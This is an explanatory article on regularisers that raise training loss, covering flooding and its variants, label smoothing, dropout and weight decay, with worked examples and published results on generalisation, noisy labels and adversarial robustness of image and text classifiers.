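# Regularisers that raise the training loss yet improve generalisation and robustness, compared with label smoothing

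## What it means for a regulariser to raise the training loss

A neural network that classifies images or texts learns from labelled examples. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to reduce a penalty score called the loss on those examples. The goal is good performance on examples outside the training set, which a falling training loss does not guarantee. A regulariser is any change to training meant to improve performance on new data rather than the fit to the training data. In *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a chapter of a standard textbook, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) write that such strategies reduce test error, "possibly at the expense of increased training error".

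Dropout switches off random neurons during training, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and label smoothing softens the labels. All three regularisers can raise the reported training loss, but the increase does not mean the same thing in each case.

### Loss, error and the gap

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit become probabilities of about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so if the picture shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. The network predicts the most probable class, cat, so it makes no error. If the correct class had a probability of 0.70 on every training example, the training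 error would be 0% and the training loss about 0.36.

Further training can raise the probability on the right class from 0.70 to 0.99 (a loss of 0.01) or 0.999 (a loss of 0.001) without changing any of the model's answers. The loss never reaches zero, because softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only when logits are infinitely far apart. It also has no upper limit, and a probability of 0.01 on the right class gives a loss of 4.6.

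Training loss is the average of the training objective over the training data, and training error is the share of training examples that the network classifies wrongly. Test loss is the average plain cross-entropy on data that the training algorithm did not use, and test error is the share of those examples that the network classifies wrongly. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) explain in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* that the goal is low error, but a differentiable stand-in such as cross-entropy makes the optimisation tractable.

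The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* says that a model with a large gap overfits. Ishida and colleagues describe how the gap grows during training. At first both losses fall, the training loss faster. Then the test loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, eventually getting close to zero.

Growing confidence is a large part of why test loss can rise while training loss falls, as artint.info's *Overfitting* explains. Suppose a two-class network gets nine of ten test examples right, always with a difference of 2 between its two logits. Its test loss is 0.33. If further training doubles every logit, its answers stay the same. On a training set that the network classifies perfectly with the same logit difference, the loss drops from 0.13 to 0.02. But the test loss climbs to 0.42, because the loss on the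 one mistake rises from 2.1 to 4.0. A regulariser that prevented the doubling would raise the training loss and lower the test loss without changing accuracy, so a lower test loss alone does not show that accuracy has improved.

### Three things that "a higher training loss" can mean

The reported training loss may be higher simply because the objective includes a penalty on the weights, deliberately altered inputs, or altered labels. The documentation of Keras, a deep-learning library, gives two reasons why a model's training loss can be much higher than its test loss. Dropout and weight penalties are active during training and off during testing, so they are reflected in the training loss but not the test loss. The displayed training loss is also an average over a whole pass through the data, during which the weights are still changing, whereas the library computes the test loss with the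 weights from the end of the pass.

With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, label smoothing sets the target to 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. No network can bring its average loss against that target below 0.50. A network that reaches this minimum assigns a probability of 0.91 to the right class on every training example, so it makes no training errors. With the same weights, its plain cross-entropy against the original labels is 0.09.

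The hard-label loss is plain cross-entropy on unaltered training inputs with their original labels. When a regulariser raises this loss at the end of training, the final network fits its training labels less tightly. The reported objective can rise even when the fit is unchanged. Ishida and colleagues point out that a network with more parameters than it needs can still reach a training loss near zero under a small amount of regularisation.

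Flooding holds the training loss at a preset level by reversing the direction of the weight updates whenever the loss falls below it. Of the ten techniques that Ishida and colleagues compare, flooding, which they proposed, is the only one that lets the user choose the level directly. With the others, the user sets a strength and finds out afterwards what loss it produced.

Only the hard-label training loss can be compared across methods. It is the plain cross-entropy averaged over the original training inputs and labels, computed from the final weights with dropout off and no penalty. A weight penalty of 0.3, a smoothing floor of 0.50 and the extra loss from altered images measure different things. Subtracting a training loss that includes any of them from the test loss gives a gap that partly reflects the regulariser's own contribution to the training loss. From here on, the generalisation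 gap means test loss minus hard-label training loss.

The hard-label loss is an average, so the same value can come from different numbers of errors. A loss of 0.056 could come from a hundred examples whose correct classes each get a probability of about 0.95, with no errors, or from ninety-nine at 0.99 and one misclassified example at 0.01. Anyone comparing methods should report the training error as well.

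### When a higher training loss pays

By definition,

test loss = hard-label training loss + generalisation gap.

A regulariser that raises the hard-label training loss lowers the test loss only if it shrinks the gap between training and test loss by more than it raises the training loss. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| | Without the regulariser | With it | Change |
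|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-label training loss | 0.01 | 0.10 | +0.09 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.59 | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| Test loss | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

If the gap had shrunk by only 0.05, the test loss would have risen to 0.64. The equation is true by definition for every network, even one that has barely begun to train, which has almost no gap and a very high test loss. It does not show that a higher training loss *causes* a smaller gap. In most of the methods discussed below, something else the method does causes both.

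*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) describes a simple setting in which a poor fit to the training data is necessary. The models are linear, and the loss is squared error, scaled so that always predicting zero gives a loss of 1 on both training and test data. Each training example has one informative coordinate and many nuisance coordinates, and the predictor has to be a combination of the training examples, as it is when a gradient method starts from zero.

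A single training example with label 1 shows the mechanism. Suppose the informative direction has variance 100 and 1,000 nuisance directions each have variance 1. If the predictor fits the label exactly, the formulas of Ranade and Sahai give a test error of 0.83, hardly better than always answering zero. Most of the example's length lies in the nuisance directions, so an exact fit puts far too little weight on the informative one. Among weight vectors that are multiples of the example, the best is ten times larger than the exact fit. It predicts 10 on the training point, for a squared training error of 81, and its test error is 0.09. Its large nuisance weights all add up on the training point but mostly cancel out on new inputs, which have unrelated nuisance values.

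The effect persists for a while as the amount of data grows. For a variance of 100 and 50,000 nuisance directions, Ranade and Sahai calculate that exact fitting needs 500 examples to reach a test error of about 0.25, while the best predictor in their class needs roughly 15. They call their setting a deliberate caricature, and they also show that a nonlinear way of combining examples avoids the need for large training error. Their proof shows that a low test error can require a large training error in a setting much simpler than a deep network, but it gives no reason to expect training errors of 81 in practice.

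### Adversarial examples and two kinds of accuracy

People use regularisers to improve a model's performance on ordinary test data and its resistance to deliberate tampering. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a limit called the perturbation radius, so that the model errs. For images, a common radius is 4/255 in the maximum norm, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 4. An attack is a procedure that searches for the most damaging change within that radius, usually by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

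Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on the same inputs under a stated attack at a stated radius, and the figure means little without both. Clean and robust accuracy can differ greatly. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on five medical datasets, some with standard training and some with adversarial training, which includes perturbed images in the training objective. On the tissue dataset PathMNIST, clean accuracy averaged over classes was 88.55% with standard training and 76.08% with adversarial training. Under a strong set of attacks at radius 4/255, the standard networks had at most 0.04% robust accuracy on any dataset, while the adversarially trained ones had between 57% and 74%.

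Mouton and colleagues trained both groups of networks with the same modern training aids, including label smoothing. Label smoothing did not protect the ordinary networks, though they did not set out to test it and had no group without it.

In the linear setting of Ranade and Sahai, too, a model can reach good test error with fewer training examples than it needs for low adversarial sensitivity. Test error depends on the average effect of the leftover nuisance weights over random inputs, but an adversary can align a perturbation with those weights, and it takes more examples to make that harmless. A method that closes the generalisation gap may therefore do nothing for robustness, and the two need to be measured separately.

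### Features, and the contrast with label smoothing

One influential account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), attributes adversarial examples to the features a network learns to rely on. It defines a feature as any function f that maps an input x to a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. A robust feature keeps a positive average even when an adversary picks the worst perturbation within the radius for every input. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs, but its correlation with the label disappears or reverses under attack. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two, since both lower the loss.

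Their best-known experiment isolates non-robust features. They changed each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, often chosen at random, and then relabelled the image with that class. The images in the resulting dataset look mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on them still did well on the ordinary test set, so the small changes must have carried predictive information. Mouton and colleagues repeated the experiment with medical images and got 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%.

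Ilyas and colleagues state some of the account's limits: adversarial examples can also arise in other ways, and their own formal definition does not quite match the intuition behind it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to the standard of usefulness and proposes a stricter one, under which a feature should stay useful across different ways of training. The words "robust" and "non-robust" still help describe what adversarial training does, but they are not a complete theory.

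Researchers usually look for a feature in a network as a direction in a layer's activations, which are the numbers the layer's neurons output for a given input. A feature-level quantity measures this hidden representation, such as how many features a layer holds, how much their directions overlap, or how much weight each one gets. Loss and accuracy measure the network's output and can stay the same while feature-level quantities change. A layer can hold more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure superposition as the number of features per neuron, so five features in two neurons give 2.5.

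*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability to attack in very small models. This relationship does not hold as a general rule, because Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features while improving robustness.

Label smoothing differs from the other regularisers in what it changes. Adversarial training changes the inputs, dropout changes the activations, and weight decay acts on the weights, whereas label smoothing changes the target. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) writes the new target as (1 − δ) times the original label plus δ/K for each of the K classes, so setting δ to zero gives ordinary cross-entropy. The formula involves the hidden layers only through the logits.

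*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) shows that in linear least-squares classification, label smoothing only multiplies the ordinary solution by a constant. This result does not show whether label smoothing changes learned features, because a linear model has no hidden layers and its features are the fixed inputs.

In a deep network, label smoothing can affect the features even though its objective contains no term for them. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target. If a network gives the right class a probability of 0.95, the gradient against a hard target of 1 is −0.05, and the update raises the logit. Against a smoothed target of 0.91, the gradient is +0.04, and the update lowers the logit. This gradient propagates back through every hidden layer and changes the weights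 there. Ordinary cross-entropy has no feature term either, yet a standard classifier learns all its features from it. Finding out whether the features stay the same under label smoothing therefore requires measuring the hidden layers of trained networks, not just reading the formula.

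## Holding the training loss at a chosen level

With flooding, the training loss falls as usual until it reaches a user-chosen value, the flood level b, and then hovers around it until training ends. Ishida and colleagues named the method after the image of water covering the bottom of a valley.

### One line of code

Networks train on mini-batches, which are small random groups of examples. For each batch the program computes the average loss J and its gradient g, the direction in which a change of the weights raises the loss fastest. An ordinary update replaces the weights w by w − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the step size. Flooding replaces J with

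|J − b| + b.

When J is above b, this expression equals J and training is unchanged. When J is below b, it equals 2b − J, whose gradient is −g, so the update becomes w + ηg. The final "+ b" does not affect the gradient and only makes the two losses equal above the flood level. In PyTorch, the method adds one line after the loss computation, `flood = (loss-b).abs()+b`, and the program then takes the gradient of `flood`.

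With b = 0.10, a batch with a loss of 0.06 has a flooded objective of |0.06 − 0.10| + 0.10 = 0.14. If the gradient has length 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, a small step changes the loss by about 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025. An ordinary update would therefore lower this batch's loss to about 0.035, while flooding raises it to about 0.085. A second step on the same batch would raise it to about 0.11, which is above b, so the third would lower it again. Flooding does not scale the step by the distance from b, so the loss keeps crossing b instead of settling on it.

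The loss to report is the batch's plain loss of 0.06, not the flooded value of 0.14. The flooded value never falls below b, however tightly the network fits.

The formula is meant for the average loss over the whole training set, but the implementation applies it to one mini-batch at a time. If b is 0.10 and the training set consists of two mini-batches with losses of 0.06 and 0.14, the average loss is 0.10 and the full-data objective is already at its minimum of 0.10. The mini-batch objective is 0.14 for each batch, so training keeps raising the first loss and lowering the second. By Jensen's inequality, the distance of the average loss from b is never more than the average distance of the batch losses from b. The mini-batch version thus minimises an upper bound on the full-data objective, and it pulls each batch's loss towards b, not just the overall average.

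### A theorem about estimating the loss

Ishida and colleagues support flooding with a theorem about any fixed classifier. Let R be the classifier's true risk, meaning its average loss over the population. Its average loss on a random sample, R̂, estimates R. Flooding replaces R̂ with |R̂ − b| + b. If b is at most R, the mean squared error of the flooded estimate is no larger than that of R̂. It is strictly smaller if b is below R and R̂ has some chance of falling below b.

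The proof uses a reflection argument. When R̂ is at least b, the two estimates are the same. When R̂ is below b, the flooded estimate is 2b − R̂, the mirror image of R̂ on the other side of b. Since R is at least b, the mirror image is at least as close to R as R̂ is. The flooded estimate is therefore no worse on any sample, so its mean squared error is no higher. When R̂ is below b, the squared error falls by 4(b − R̂)(R − b), where neither bracket is negative. With b = 0.10, R = 0.25 and R̂ = 0.06, it drops from 0.0361 to 0.0121.

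The theorem does not cover training, because it applies only to a classifier fixed before the sample is drawn. Flooding the estimate leaves that classifier's R unchanged, whereas flooding during training changes the weights and therefore R. The training loss is also low because the network has fitted this particular sample, which cannot happen with a fixed classifier. For a fixed classifier and 50,000 examples, R̂ would rarely be far from R, and flooding would hardly alter the estimate unless b were very close to R. The theorem gives no reason to expect better test accuracy, so the case for flooding rests on experiments.

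### Large gains on noisy labels, small ones on benchmarks

Ishida and colleagues began with three synthetic two-class problems: two overlapping Gaussian clouds in ten dimensions, two interleaved spirals, and two classes separated by a sine-shaped boundary. Training sets had 100 examples (100 per class for the spirals), with 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels flipped at random. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 500 neurons for 500 epochs (passes through the data). In each of ten trials, they tried loss levels from 0 to 0.50 and kept the one with the best accuracy on a validation set held out from training.

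The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent. With early stopping, the weights are those from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. The mean b is for flooding without early stopping.

| Data | Flipped labels | Plain | Flooding | Mean b | Early stopping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 1% | 90.52 | 92.13 | 0.17 | 90.41 | 92.13 |
| | 5% | 84.79 | 88.03 | 0.22 | 85.85 | 88.15 |
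| | 10% | 78.44 | 83.59 | 0.32 | 81.09 | 83.87 |
| Spiral | 1% | 97.72 | 98.72 | 0.03 | 97.72 | 98.26 |
| | 5% | 89.94 | 93.90 | 0.12 | 91.37 | 93.51 |
| | 10% | 82.38 | 87.64 | 0.24 | 84.48 | 88.01 |
| Sinusoid | 1% | 94.62 | 94.66 | 0.05 | 94.52 | 95.42 |
| | 5% | 87.85 | 90.19 | 0.11 | 90.56 | 91.16 |
| | 10% | 78.47 | 85.78 | 0.25 | 83.88 | 85.10 |

At 10% noise, the gains are five to seven points. If the same share of test labels is flipped, no classifier could score above about 85.4% on the noisiest Gaussian data, so flooding achieved most of the possible improvement.

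Early stopping achieves part of flooding's gain without gradient ascent. At 10% noise, it recovers about half of the gain on the Gaussians, 40% on the spirals and three quarters on the sinusoid. At 5% noise on the sinusoid, it does slightly better than flooding alone. Adding early stopping to flooding changes accuracy by less than a point in every row, so a flooded network can train to the end with little loss of accuracy. Ishida and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because the best stopping epoch may differ between runs.

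The benchmark experiments used image datasets with their original labels, 500 epochs of training and loss levels from 0.00 to 0.10. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, flooding raised accuracy from 88.05% to 89.61% when training also included data augmentation (random crops and flips) and a falling learning rate. Without either of these, accuracy fell from 75.38% to 75.31%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, flooding raised accuracy from 63.38% to 63.70% with both additions and lowered it from 46.00% to 45.83% with neither. Early stopping does not explain the CIFAR-10 gain, since the network trained without flooding reached only 88.06% with it.

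Apart from that case, all gains without early stopping were below one point. On a house-number dataset with weight decay, the best level on the validation data was zero, which means no flooding. The benchmark results are single figures, reported without the spread over repeated runs, so the smaller gains may be within sampling error.

A later re-test of flooding by Bae, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *AdaFlood*, was less favourable. They trained a different network three times per setting, with augmentation, a falling learning rate and early stopping. Flooding scored 87.57% on CIFAR-10 against 87.80% for the plain network, and 55.88% on CIFAR-100 against 56.59%. Adding a weight penalty raised all the scores, but flooding still scored lower than the plain network. *AdaFlood* proposes a competing method, and its search for the flood level started at 0.01, which excluded zero, the setting that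 turns flooding off. Even so, a level of 0.01 is close to no flooding, and the result makes it hard to promise a gain on clean, well-augmented images.

### What happens while the loss hovers

A network trained with flooding can usually still memorise its training labels. A misclassified example has a probability of at most one half on its correct class, so its loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the average hard-label loss is 0.10, at most about 14% of the training examples can be misclassified. There may be none, since the average loss would also be 0.10 if every example had a probability of 0.905 on its correct class. Ishida and colleagues found that training accuracy eventually fell as the flood level rose, but training error was often still zero at the level chosen using validation data.

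With flooding, the test loss often drops early in training, climbs as the network grows overconfident, and drops again once flooding takes effect. Ishida and colleagues saw this within about 100 epochs. The test loss can change without any change in accuracy, as in the earlier example of the doubled logits. In *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding* (2024), Holland and Nakatani found that flooding cut the gap between test and training loss on CIFAR-10 from 3.265 to 1.239, with accuracy comparable to that of plain training.

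Ishida and colleagues suspect that the weights drift at a constant loss into a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. They plotted the loss along a line through weight space for the network when its training loss first fell below the chosen level b, for the same network at the end of training, and for one trained without flooding. The test loss became lower and flatter during flooding. Such plots show only one direction among millions and cannot establish that flatness caused the better accuracy.

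Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, give a reason why flooding might favour flat regions. One step down followed by one step up nearly cancel. What remains is approximately

w − (η²/2) ∇‖g‖²,

a much smaller step in the direction that shortens the gradient. The derivation uses the same loss function for both steps, whereas in practice they involve different batches. Their gradients do not cancel exactly, and the leftover is proportional to η, not η², so random movement can swamp the drift in any single pair of steps. Ishida and colleagues also found that flooded networks often had *larger* training-loss gradients than plain ones. This fits the derivation only if flooding seeks small gradients among weights with a loss near b, because at a loss near zero the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes anyway.

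None of these measurements concerns the hidden features, although a reversed update acts on every layer of the network.

### Choosing the level

The standard way to choose the level is to train with several values, including zero, and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. Ishida and colleagues searched levels up to 0.10 for clean images and up to 0.50 for the noisy synthetic data.

The best level is higher when labels are noisier, because noise raises the loss that even a perfect model must incur. Suppose the only ambiguity in a two-class problem is that 10% of the labels are flipped. Without information about which labels were flipped, the best prediction gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the other class 0.1, for an average loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. The corresponding loss is 0.199 for 5% noise and 0.056 for 1%. A network can get below these values on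 its training data only by learning something about individual flips, which doesn't help on new examples. The mean levels for the spiral and sinusoid data (0.03 and 0.05 at 1% noise, 0.12 and 0.11 at 5%, and 0.24 and 0.25 at 10%) rise with these values and stay a little under them. The Gaussian clouds overlap, which adds to the unavoidable loss and raises b.

If a network that could fit clean labels perfectly starts to misclassify training examples, and validation accuracy also falls, the level b is too high. Liu and colleagues note that a large b can keep the network from converging, while a tiny one has almost no effect. Counting the share of updates that use gradient ascent is a simple way to check whether b is too small, because a share near zero means that flooding is inactive.

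Other regularisers change the loss that the flood level b is compared with. Label smoothing at strength 0.1 with ten classes keeps the smoothed loss above 0.50, so a flood level of 0.10 applied to that loss would have no effect. With dropout, the program compares b with the loss of a network that has some neurons switched off. The hard-label loss of the full network may end up lower than b, so the user still has to measure it after training.

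Liu and colleagues tried to narrow the search for b using gradient accordance, the average cosine between the gradients of different batches, computed between examples of different classes. A positive value means that a step on one batch tends to reduce the loss on others. They set b to the training loss at the point where gradient accordance changes sign, which they take to show that the network is about to overfit. They associate overfitting with negative values in their definition, but describe a turn from negative to positive when discussing their plots, so the validation loss is a safer guide to the turning point.

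No formula gives the threshold, so it must be found by search. Holland and Nakatani list this choice as their biggest open problem, and *Flooding Regularization for Stable Training of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023), which applies the method to image generators, also notes that no one has shown a suitable range for supervised learning. In Holland and Nakatani's runs on CIFAR-10, the chosen flood level averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so validation did little to narrow it down.

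### Levels for individual examples

If two examples have losses of 0.01 and 0.19, their mean is already 0.10, so plain flooding at b = 0.10 has nothing to correct. In *iFlood*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) apply the formula to each example separately, so training raises the first loss and lowers the second. Their reason was that flooding's objective and its implementation can diverge, which makes the method unstable. Bae and colleagues describe that instability as runs reaching solutions that differ in how well they generalise and in what they predict for individual examples.

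iFlood, the per-example version, has an effect similar to label smoothing. In the earlier ten-class example, both label smoothing and iFlood with b = 0.094 pull the probability of the correct class towards 0.91. Label smoothing also pulls the other nine classes towards equal shares of the remainder, while iFlood doesn't constrain how they divide it. Plain flooding with the same b constrains only the average loss, so it sets neither the correct class's probability on each example nor the split among the other classes.

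Because iFlood uses the same level for every example, it pushes even a mislabelled image towards high confidence in its false label (97% when b = 0.03). AdaFlood, by Bae and colleagues, sets a separate level for each example, using auxiliary networks that did not train on it. If such a network gives the stated label a probability p, the level is −ln[(1 − γ)p + γ], where the user chooses γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, an easy example with p = 0.98 gets a level of 0.01, and a probable labelling error with p = 0.02 gets 0.67.

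In the same re-test, AdaFlood reached 88.38% on CIFAR-10 and 57.25% on CIFAR-100, each about 0.6 points above plain training. Its advantage over the other versions grew when Bae and colleagues corrupted many labels. AdaFlood requires extra training, which they reduce by fine-tuning the last layers of one auxiliary network instead of training ten from scratch.

Holland and Nakatani keep one threshold for all examples but make the switch between descent and ascent gradual. They multiply each example's gradient by x/√(x² + 1), where x is the example's loss minus the threshold. At a threshold of 0.10, an example with a loss of 0.06 gets a weight of −0.04, which pushes its loss up slightly, while a badly misclassified example with a loss of 4.6 gets a weight of 0.98, which pushes its loss down. On CIFAR-100, the gap between test and training loss was 2.701, compared with 3.114 for flooding and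 7.603 for plain training. Accuracy was again similar across methods.

*Jitter* (Cai, Peng and Du, 2021) avoids the search by drawing a new level at random for every update, for instance from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The paper calculates an "effective" flood level of 0.40, which is a misleading guide to where the loss will settle. At any positive loss, more than half the draws fall below it and produce ordinary descent. At a loss of 0.10, about 54% of updates descend and 46% ascend, so the average push is still towards zero, but much weaker.

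### Flooding under attack

Liu and colleagues tested flooding directly against adversarial attacks, on text. They fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, on five classification tasks and attacked the results with three programs that alter words until the prediction changes. TextFooler, for example, finds the words that matter most to the model and swaps in synonyms. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the accuracies in per cent were:

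| Training | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 41.3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 92.8 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 43.7 |
| Flooding | 93.4 | 26.4 | 24.6 | 48.3 |
| Flooding-X | 93.1 | 34.9 | 27.7 | 51.7 |

Flooding more than doubled accuracy under the TextFooler attack without reducing clean accuracy. An epoch took 272 seconds, compared with 1,305 for adversarial training. The results went in the same direction on all five tasks, though adversarial training was slightly more accurate than Flooding-X under TextFooler on one.

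Three things weaken this as evidence of robustness. Flooding-X differs from ordinary flooding only in how it finds b, yet it beat ordinary flooding with b searched in steps of 0.01 by 8.5 points under TextFooler. Either robust accuracy is extremely sensitive to b, as Liu and colleagues report, or it varies a lot between runs. The adversarial-training baseline prepares the model for changes to the numerical vectors that represent words, but the test changes the words themselves. Finally, the attacks search for damaging substitutions by querying the model repeatedly, and flooding alters the model's confidence, which can mislead the search even where such a substitution exists. Only an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, could rule this out, and Liu and colleagues did not run one.

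A loss that changes little when the weights move may still change sharply when the input does, so flatness doesn't establish robustness to input perturbations. Liu and colleagues show a smoother loss under random noise added to the inputs, but random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial perturbation.

There is even less evidence for images, since the main experiments of Ishida and colleagues, Bae and colleagues, and Holland and Nakatani include no adversarial attacks. For text, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences for text models, cites *Flooding-X*, but the citation alone doesn't show that the result was replicated. Until someone runs a strong adaptive test, flooding is better treated as a way to limit overfitting than as a defence.

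## Dropout and weight decay, and training that sees the data only once

Like flooding, dropout and weight decay can lower the test loss when a network trains on the same examples many times. Large language models often train on most of their text only once, which leaves little overfitting to prevent. A method that worsens the fit to the training data then usually worsens the test loss too.

### Removing activations at random

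During training, dropout sets each activation to zero with probability q, called the dropout rate. It chooses at random again for every example at every update, and multiplies the remaining activations by 1/(1 − q). With q = 0.5, an activation of 0.8 becomes either 0 or 1.6, so its average is still 0.8. At test time, dropout removes nothing, and the activations don't need rescaling because the next layer was trained on activations with the same average.

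Dropout may remove any neuron during training, so a network cannot depend on a neuron that is useful only alongside a few particular others. Training therefore favours weights that spread evidence over several neurons, which may also change how many features a layer represents.

Dropout adds noise to the displayed loss. It can also raise the hard-label loss, because the weights have to work for many random subsets of neurons and so do not fit as well as they could when every neuron is present.

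### Dropout as a penalty on the weights

An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) shows that in linear regression, dropout on the inputs is equivalent to an L2 penalty applied after rescaling each input to a common size.

Suppose a model predicts y with the sum Σ wⱼxⱼ. Dropout replaces each input xⱼ with a random x̃ⱼ, which has mean xⱼ and variance xⱼ² · q/(1 − q). The expected squared error of a random prediction is the square of its average error plus its variance. The removals are independent, so their variances add up:

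E(y − Σ wⱼx̃ⱼ)² = (y − Σ wⱼxⱼ)² + q/(1 − q) · Σ wⱼ²xⱼ².

Averaging the last term over the training set gives q/(1 − q) · Σ sⱼwⱼ², where sⱼ is the mean of xⱼ². Dropout therefore minimises the ordinary squared error plus a data-dependent L2 penalty, which is larger for weights on inputs with large values.

Suppose a model with one weight predicts wx and is trained on two points, (x = 1, y = 1.4) and (x = 2, y = 1.8). The best fit is w = 1, with errors of 0.4 and −0.2 and a mean squared error of 0.10. The mean of x² is 2.5, so dropout at q = 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.25 × 2.5 × w² = 0.625w², which moves the minimum to w = 0.8. With dropout off, the errors at this weight are 0.6 and 0.2, and the training loss doubles to 0.20. With dropout on, the loss is 0.60, so most of the apparent increase comes from the noise rather than the poorer fit.

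The smaller weight predicts new data better only if the true slope is below 0.9, halfway between the two fitted values. Shrinkage helps when noise in the training data has made the fitted weight too large, and otherwise it adds error.

A plain L2 penalty of 0.625w² would also shrink the weight by 20% here. But if the units of x change so that the inputs become 10 and 20, the same penalty shrinks the weight by only 0.25%, while dropout still shrinks it by 20%.

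In classification, the penalty also depends on the predictions. In a two-class logistic model, each example's contribution to sⱼ is approximately proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. Rare features that produce confident predictions therefore incur little penalty, an observation by Wager and colleagues that *Dropout Regularization in Extended Generalized Linear Models based on Double Exponential Families* (2023) repeats. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves that dropout works better than an L2 penalty on some data distributions and worse on others. These results concern linear models. In a deep network, removing a neuron changes every later layer, so the formulas are only a rough guide.

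### Shrinking the weights

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each update:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg,

where η is the learning rate, g the gradient of the loss and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, each update removes 0.01% of the weight. A weight with no gradient would lose 63% of its size in 10,000 updates, so only weights that the gradient keeps rebuilding stay large.

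With weight decay, the weights stop changing when the gradient of the hard-label loss, g, equals −λw. This gradient is not zero, so the loss could still fall if the weights were allowed to grow. In a classifier, weight decay limits the growth of the logits, which can raise the hard-label loss without causing any training errors.

For plain gradient descent, adding an L2 penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss gives exactly the same update. The two differ under Adam, a widely used optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its typical size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the two rules, which in simplified form are:

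- Adam with an L2 penalty: w ← w − η(m + λw)/√v
- AdamW, with separate weight decay: w ← w − ηm/√v − ηλw

Here m is a running average of the gradient and √v is the gradient's typical size. Suppose two weights both equal 1, their gradients have typical sizes of 1 and 10, and η and λ are as before. The L2 penalty removes about 0.0001 from the first weight and 0.00001 from the second, while AdamW removes 0.0001 from both.

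*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed AdamW and proved that no L2 coefficient can reproduce its effect under an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. AdamW is now widely used, although *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes that the reason for its advantage is not well understood. The loss shown in a training log may include an L2 penalty, but AdamW adds no term to it.

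### Why a single pass leaves little gap to close

A language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining is the long first phase, on general text. If it passes over the text only once, each batch is new to the network when its loss is computed. As long as the batches resemble the test data and dropout is off, each batch's loss is an unbiased estimate of the current network's test loss. A running average of these losses follows the test loss closely but lags slightly because the network keeps improving.

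After a single pass through the data, the generalisation gap is small but need not be zero, because it is measured with the final weights, which have been trained once on each example. Suppose the gap is 0.01 and a regulariser raises the hard-label training loss by 0.05. Even if the regulariser removes the whole gap, the test loss rises by 0.04. The same arithmetic applies to label smoothing. Repeated passes can open a much larger gap, so a regulariser has more to reduce.

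In a single pass, then, a regulariser has to help mainly by lowering the training loss, and weight decay can do this. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) report that weight decay lowers the training loss and improves stability when language models are trained for nearly one epoch. They argue that it is never useful as an explicit regulariser and works only by changing the course of training. The balance condition g = −λw describes where training would settle if it continued long enough, but a single pass can end well before that point, so how quickly the network learns may matter more.

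### Dropout in single-pass pretraining

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested dropout in this setting. They pretrained BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words, on a 10-billion-token sample of web text. They also pretrained two versions of Pythia, which predicts the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters (weights). The main comparisons used dropout rates of 0.1 for BERT and 0.3 for Pythia, and an "early dropout" schedule that switched dropout off after 35% of training.

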